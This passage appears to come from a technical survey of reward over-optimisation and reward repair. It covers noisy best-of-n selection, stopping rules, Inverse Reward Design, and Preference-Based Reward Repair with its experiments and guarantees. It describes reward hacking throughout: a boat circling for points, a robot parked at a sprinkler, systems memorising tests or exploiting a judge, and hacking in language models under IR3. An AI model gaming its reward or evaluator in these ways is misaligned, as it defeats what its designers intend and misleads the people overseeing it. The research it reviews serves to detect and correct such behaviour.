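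*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) uses a form of soft selection that adds random noise to the scores. The noise is meant to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model, but it also limits over-optimisation. In experiments on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, best-of-n became worse beyond some n, while the noisy versions did not. The best amount of noise depends on the proxy's error and on how rare the best answers are, which a designer may not know.

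Jain and colleagues also cite a limit on what any selection method can guarantee. Let ε be the proxy's root-mean-square error under the reference policy, and suppose a target policy always gives an answer that the reference policy gives with probability 1/C. For any method, there is some true reward and some proxy with that error for which the method falls short of the target by at least

¼ × √C × ε

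If the answer occurs once in 100 attempts and ε is 0.1, the shortfall is at least ¼ × 10 × 0.1 = 0.25.

### Choosing a stopping point from partial measurements

The proxy return is a poor guide to when to stop optimising. With proxy A, it climbs from 0.78 to 0.93 between n = 8 and n = 64, while the true return falls by almost half. A designer who waits for the proxy return to level off will stop far too late, so deciding when to stop requires some measurement of the true reward, such as expert reviews or a more expensive judge.

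The measurement doesn't need to be very precise. With proxy A, every n from 5 to 12 gives a true return of at least 0.65, compared with 0.68 at the peak. Relying on a small sample is also less risky when n is small. A sample of 1,000 answers will probably miss an exploit that occurs once in 10,000, but best-of-8 returns that exploit at most 8 times in 10,000. This is a small risk unless a single use is catastrophic.

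The same sample is much less informative when n is large. When n is 100, the returned answer is in the top 1 percent by proxy score about 63 percent of the time, but only about ten of the 1,000 sampled answers are in that range. The designer can devote more of the reviews to high-scoring answers, where exploits are most likely to be.

The measurements have to stay independent of the optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* warns that even summary results leak information if they repeatedly influence selection or stopping, and recommends a final test set that nobody has used for either. It also distinguishes independent prompts from an independent judge. Grading new prompts with the old judge can reveal that a system has memorised its test cases, but only a different judge can reveal a weakness in the old one that the system can exploit on every prompt.

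## Can reward repair be made systematic and come with a guarantee?

Limiting policies or optimisation leaves the faulty proxy in place. A designer can instead try to infer the correction g, the difference between the true reward and the proxy, without writing a patch for each exploit. The evidence can come from the reward the designer has already written or from people's comparisons of how trained policies behave.

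### The written reward as evidence

Designers write rewards with particular situations in mind, and *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) builds on this fact. The paper assumes that a designer tends to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. The written reward is then evidence about what the designer wants in that environment, but it gives the program little information about situations that training lacked.

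Rewards in this model are weighted sums of measured features, such as the number of steps on grass. The probability that a set of weights w is the true one is proportional to

P(w) × e^(β × V(w)) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of those weights before anyone sees the written reward. V(w) is the value under w of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. β is higher for a more reliable designer. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written.

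Suppose a designer can write one of two rewards for a robot, one that sends it around a lawn and one that sends it straight across. A designer who wants to protect the grass values the detour at 8 and the crossing at 5, and one who cares mostly about speed values them at 8 and 9. With β = 1, the first designer would write the detour reward with probability e^8/(e^8 + e^5), or 95 percent, and the second with probability 27 percent. If both kinds of designer are equally common, a robot that receives the detour reward can infer a 78 percent probability that its designer wants to protect the grass.

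Now suppose the robot later meets lava. Neither training route crossed lava, so the weight on lava didn't affect the value of either route, and the written reward gives no information about that weight. The robot might consider weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely. A short route over one lava cell is worth 8 plus the lava weight, and a longer route is worth 6. The short route is worth 8 on average, so a robot that maximises the average drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot maximise the worst case over a sample of likely weights. The worst case is −2 for the short route and 6 for the longer one, so the robot takes the longer route. If the true weights are in the sample, the true value of the chosen route can't be lower than its worst case.

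They tested this in small grid worlds where training maps had no lava and test maps were 5 percent lava. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. When two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava, it coped by heading for a target that both detected. All methods did worse when the program first sorted terrain into the known types. The literal robot did worse because some lava was likely to be classified as the target. The cautious robot did worse because the sorting made it harder to infer the weights and how uncertain they were.

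A cautious robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The robot's behavior also depends on the choice of zero point. If staying put has a value of 0 under every set of weights, the robot moves only when moving is better than 0 under all of them.

The more serious limit for a designer patching exploits is the assumption that the written reward works well in training. The boat in CoastRunners circled the lagoon during training, so an inference based on that assumption would count the circling as evidence of what OpenAI wanted.

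### Repair from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Human Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, drop that assumption. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), works on proxies that already produce bad behaviour in training:

1. Train a policy on the proxy plus the current correction, which starts at zero.
2. Record runs of this policy and of a reference policy.
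3. Ask a person which run is better in each pair made up of one run from each policy.
4. Fit a new correction to all the comparisons collected so far, and go back to step 1.

The correction is a neural network that gives a number for each combination of state, action and next state. As in most preference learning, the model assumes that a person prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^−(return of run 1 − return of run 2)). Many corrections can fit the same comparisons, and the training loss chooses between them:

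loss = misfit to the comparisons + λ₁ × squared corrections to both runs, in pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly + λ₂ × squared corrections to the preferred run, in all other pairs

The squared corrections are averaged over the pairs in question. The λ₁ term penalizes changes where the proxy agreed with the person. The λ₂ term penalizes raising the reward of the preferred run but not lowering the reward of the rejected one. Suppose an exploit has a proxy return of 14, a reference run has 10, and the person prefers the reference run. For the model to give that preference a probability of 95 percent, the reference run must lead by about 3. It starts 4 behind, so the gap has to change by about 7. Lowering the exploit by 7 adds nothing to the λ₂ term, whereas raising the reference run by 7 adds 49λ₂.

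Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prefer lowering the proxy's reward because people's proxies are more often too generous than too harsh. They say overly generous proxies account for most of the known examples of reward hacking. Both weights shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so the comparisons can eventually override this preference.

The loop automates the series of penalties in the earlier example, where exploits A, B and C had proxy returns of 15, 14 and 12, and the honest policy had 10. Suppose the reference policy's proxy return and true return are both 6. Training finds A, the person prefers the reference policy, and the correction lowers A's proxy return below the reference policy's. The same happens with B and then C, unless the network has already generalised the correction to them. Training then finds the honest policy. The person prefers it to the reference policy, and its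 proxy return is also higher, so the corrections stop.

The loop can also stop too soon. If a fourth exploit had a proxy return of 11 and a true return of 7, training would find it before the honest policy. The person would correctly prefer it to the reference policy, and the proxy would also rank it higher, so the loop would stop without reaching the honest policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a small example of the same failure.

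They also prove that comparing against a reference policy can greatly reduce the number of preferences needed. In a favourable one-step problem with n actions and error-free preferences, their method finds the best action after one comparison. Comparing random pairs takes at least n/2 comparisons on average, because only a pair containing the overrated action can expose it.

### Tests on four faulty proxies

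Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in the traffic, pandemic, insulin and gardening environments described earlier, with a harder layout for the garden. The baselines included learning a reward from comparisons alone, and training on the unrepaired proxy with a penalty for leaving the reference policy. Another baseline, from *Residual Reward Models* (2025), also adds a learned correction to a proxy, but it omits the λ₁ and λ₂ terms and does not compare runs with a reference policy.

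| Environment | Comparisons per round | Comparisons for two repairs | True return after two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 361 | 722 | Higher than every baseline |
| Traffic | 361 | 722 | Level with learning from comparisons alone |
| Insulin | 1,521 | 3,042 | Higher than every baseline |
| Pandemic | 6,241 | 12,482 | Higher than every baseline |

Averaged over three runs, the method by the end matched or beat every baseline and beat the reference policy in all four environments. With nine runs, its advantage over each baseline that used comparisons was statistically significant in at least one round in every environment except traffic. This is a lenient test, since significance in a single round is enough.

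A program, rather than a person, generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random errors. At a minute per comparison, a person would need 208 hours for two repairs in the pandemic environment, although rating the 158 recorded runs in each round would be faster than judging all 6,241 pairs.

The gardening environment, where a sprinkler gives the robot false proxy reward, shows why the baselines struggled. The *Residual Reward Models* baseline compared only runs that headed for the sprinkler. Runs that passed more plants on the way won those comparisons, so the correction raised the reward along that path and the robot never explored the rest of the garden. Learning from comparisons alone produced a reward for entering any cell with a plant, so the robot stayed at one plant. Without the λ₁ and λ₂ terms, the correction in the team's own method raised the reward of whatever the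 reference policy did, and the robot copied that policy's incomplete route.

Other tests examined the method's limits. Performance in the garden fell when the noise in the preferences was doubled, so that a pair previously labelled correctly 90 percent of the time was labelled correctly only 75 percent of the time. The method also never came close to the best return in the garden when it started from a random neural network instead of a meaningful proxy. It could still repair proxies that were too harsh, though the one in the garden needed more comparisons. In the insulin environment, training a policy on the repaired reward for much longer than in the repair rounds eventually lowered its true reward, so the repaired reward still contained an exploitable error.

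### The regret bound

A variant of the method has a bound on its regret, adapted from one by Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*. In each round, regret is the gap between the best true return and the average true return of the two policies that the program runs. The bound assumes that:

- the true return of a run is a weighted sum of d known features;
- the list of weights has length at most W, and the list of features has length at most B;
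- preferences follow the probability formula given above;
- the program knows the transition probabilities.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is at most 1/e, the total regret over T rounds is at most of the order of

C₁ × (κ√λ × W + κ√d + BW√d) × √(Td)

ignoring logarithms. Here λ is a constant of at least B/κ, and κ is large when some preferences are nearly certain, because such preferences reveal little about the size of a difference. (The formula in the paper's main text leaves out the κ before √d, but the detailed version in the appendix includes it.) Since the total grows with √T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. A second theorem covers unknown transition probabilities. Its bound also grows with √T, but it depends on the number of states and actions and the length of a run as well.

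The constant C₁, which must be at least 1, controls when the program stops using the reference policy. The program keeps a list of policies that could still be the best, given the comparisons so far. It compares the trained policy with the reference policy only if both are on the list and the most informative pair is at most C₁ times as informative as this pair. Otherwise it compares the two policies in the most informative pair. Without this rule, a reference policy with a true return 4 below the best would add 2 to the regret in every round, and the total would grow with T.

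Nobody can compute such a list for complex learned rewards, so the tests on the four faulty proxies always used the reference policy, which corresponds to C₁ = 0. The bound therefore does not apply to those tests. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked the variant separately on three random problems with six states and three actions. Regret grew more slowly than √T over the second half of 50,000 rounds, as predicted.

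But the bound is extremely loose at this scale. With the team's values (d = 18, B = 4, W = 1.5 and κ of about 405), it is about 80 million for C₁ = 1, while no choice of policies could lose more than 12 per round, or 600,000 in total. The team also had to make the program rule out policies far more readily than the theorem allows, since otherwise it would have ruled out none in any feasible number of rounds.

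### The guarantee for the trained policy

Theorem 4.3 covers the version with C₁ = 0 and needs no known features. Its assumptions are strict in other ways:

- Preferences contain no errors, and the person always prefers the run with less regret. For a single run, regret adds up how much worse each action was than the best one available.
- Each round compares every run the trained policy could produce with every run the reference policy could produce.
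- The repaired reward reproduces every preference, and λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero.
- Training finds a best policy for the repaired reward.
- All runs begin in the same state.

Under these assumptions, whenever training finds the same policy in two successive rounds, that policy's true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. The proof takes three steps:

1. By the repaired reward, every run of the trained policy has zero regret, because the policy is optimal for it. No run of the reference policy can have less.
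2. The repaired reward ranks these runs as the person did, and the person ranked them by true regret. So no run of the trained policy has more true regret than any run of the reference policy.
3. The same is then true of the averages. A policy's average true regret is the gap between its true return and the best possible one, so the trained policy's true return is at least as high.

Regret and return can rank runs differently when luck is involved, because a reckless action that happens to turn out well has both high return and high regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that most methods assume people judge runs by the reward collected, and that recent work casts doubt on this assumption. The tests on the four proxies still used return because computing regret required too much computation.

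The second step proves much more than the theorem states. If the reference policy acts at random, one of its possible runs makes the best choice at every step and has zero true regret. Every run of the trained policy must then also have zero true regret, which makes the policy optimal. The guarantee is this strong because the theorem assumes exhaustive comparisons. A robot with four actions and 100 steps has about 10^60 possible action sequences, but the gardening test recorded only 19 runs of each policy per round.

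*Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking as occurring when the trained policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The theorem rules this out directly, as Corollary 4.5 states. Corollary 4.4 states that the repaired and true rewards are also unhackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, but only over a set containing the trained policy and the reference policy.

### A good policy from a hackable reward

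The guarantee is compatible with Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues, under which only a trivial or equivalent proxy is unhackable over all policies. In the four-answer example, the true rewards for bad, fair and good answers and the exploit are 0, 1, 2 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 0, 1, 3 and 5. The reference policy always gives fair answers. Training first finds the exploit, the person prefers the fair answer, and the correction lowers the exploit's proxy reward to, say, −2. Training then finds the policy that always gives good answers. The person prefers this policy to the reference policy, and the proxy also assigns it a higher return, so the repair ends with the best possible true return.

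The repaired rewards are 0, 1, 3 and −2, which are not equivalent to the true rewards. The first three are the unpatched proxy rewards from the earlier three-answer example, so every pair reversed there is still reversed. Theorem 4.3 allows these reversals because it compares the trained policy only with the reference policy. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to those two policies alone, because a set of two policies contains no open set.

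The remaining error can still do harm if the designer uses the repaired reward in a new environment. Suppose the program must choose there between a safe method that always gives a fair answer and a risky one that gives a good answer 40 percent of the time and a bad one otherwise. The risky method has a lower true return (0.8 against 1) but a higher repaired return (1.2 against 1), so the program learns to choose it. The designer would have to repeat the comparisons in the new environment to discover this.

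### What repair needs that a patch does not

To write an ordinary patch, a designer has to notice an exploit and describe it. Preference-Based Reward Repair doesn't require a description, but it does require a reference policy whose behaviour contrasts usefully with the exploit. That policy doesn't have to be good, since a randomly initialised one worked about as well as the original in the four environments. Random behaviour is harmless in a simulator, but giving real patients random doses of insulin to collect comparisons would be dangerous.

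The method also needs someone who can tell which run is better. In the gardening environment, every plant looks watered to a robot standing at the sprinkler. A person who saw only what the robot saw would prefer the exploit, and the correction would leave the exploit's reward unchanged or even raise it. The simulated preferences came from the true reward, so they could not contain this error. Comparisons are therefore most useful for exploits that are hard to describe in a formula but easy to recognise.

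Finally, the comparisons have to cover the behaviour that matters. An exploit that appears in no recorded run gets corrected only if the network happens to generalise to it. *IR3* (2026), which repairs the rewards of language models, has a similar limit. It splits an inferred reward into a clean part and a part that rewards hacking. One of its remedies automatically raises the penalty on the hacking part until that part's average falls below a chosen ceiling, and the paper describes this as a guarantee once training has converged. But the ceiling applies only to hacking that the method has identified, so an exploit it mistakes for clean reward can grow without triggering the penalty.
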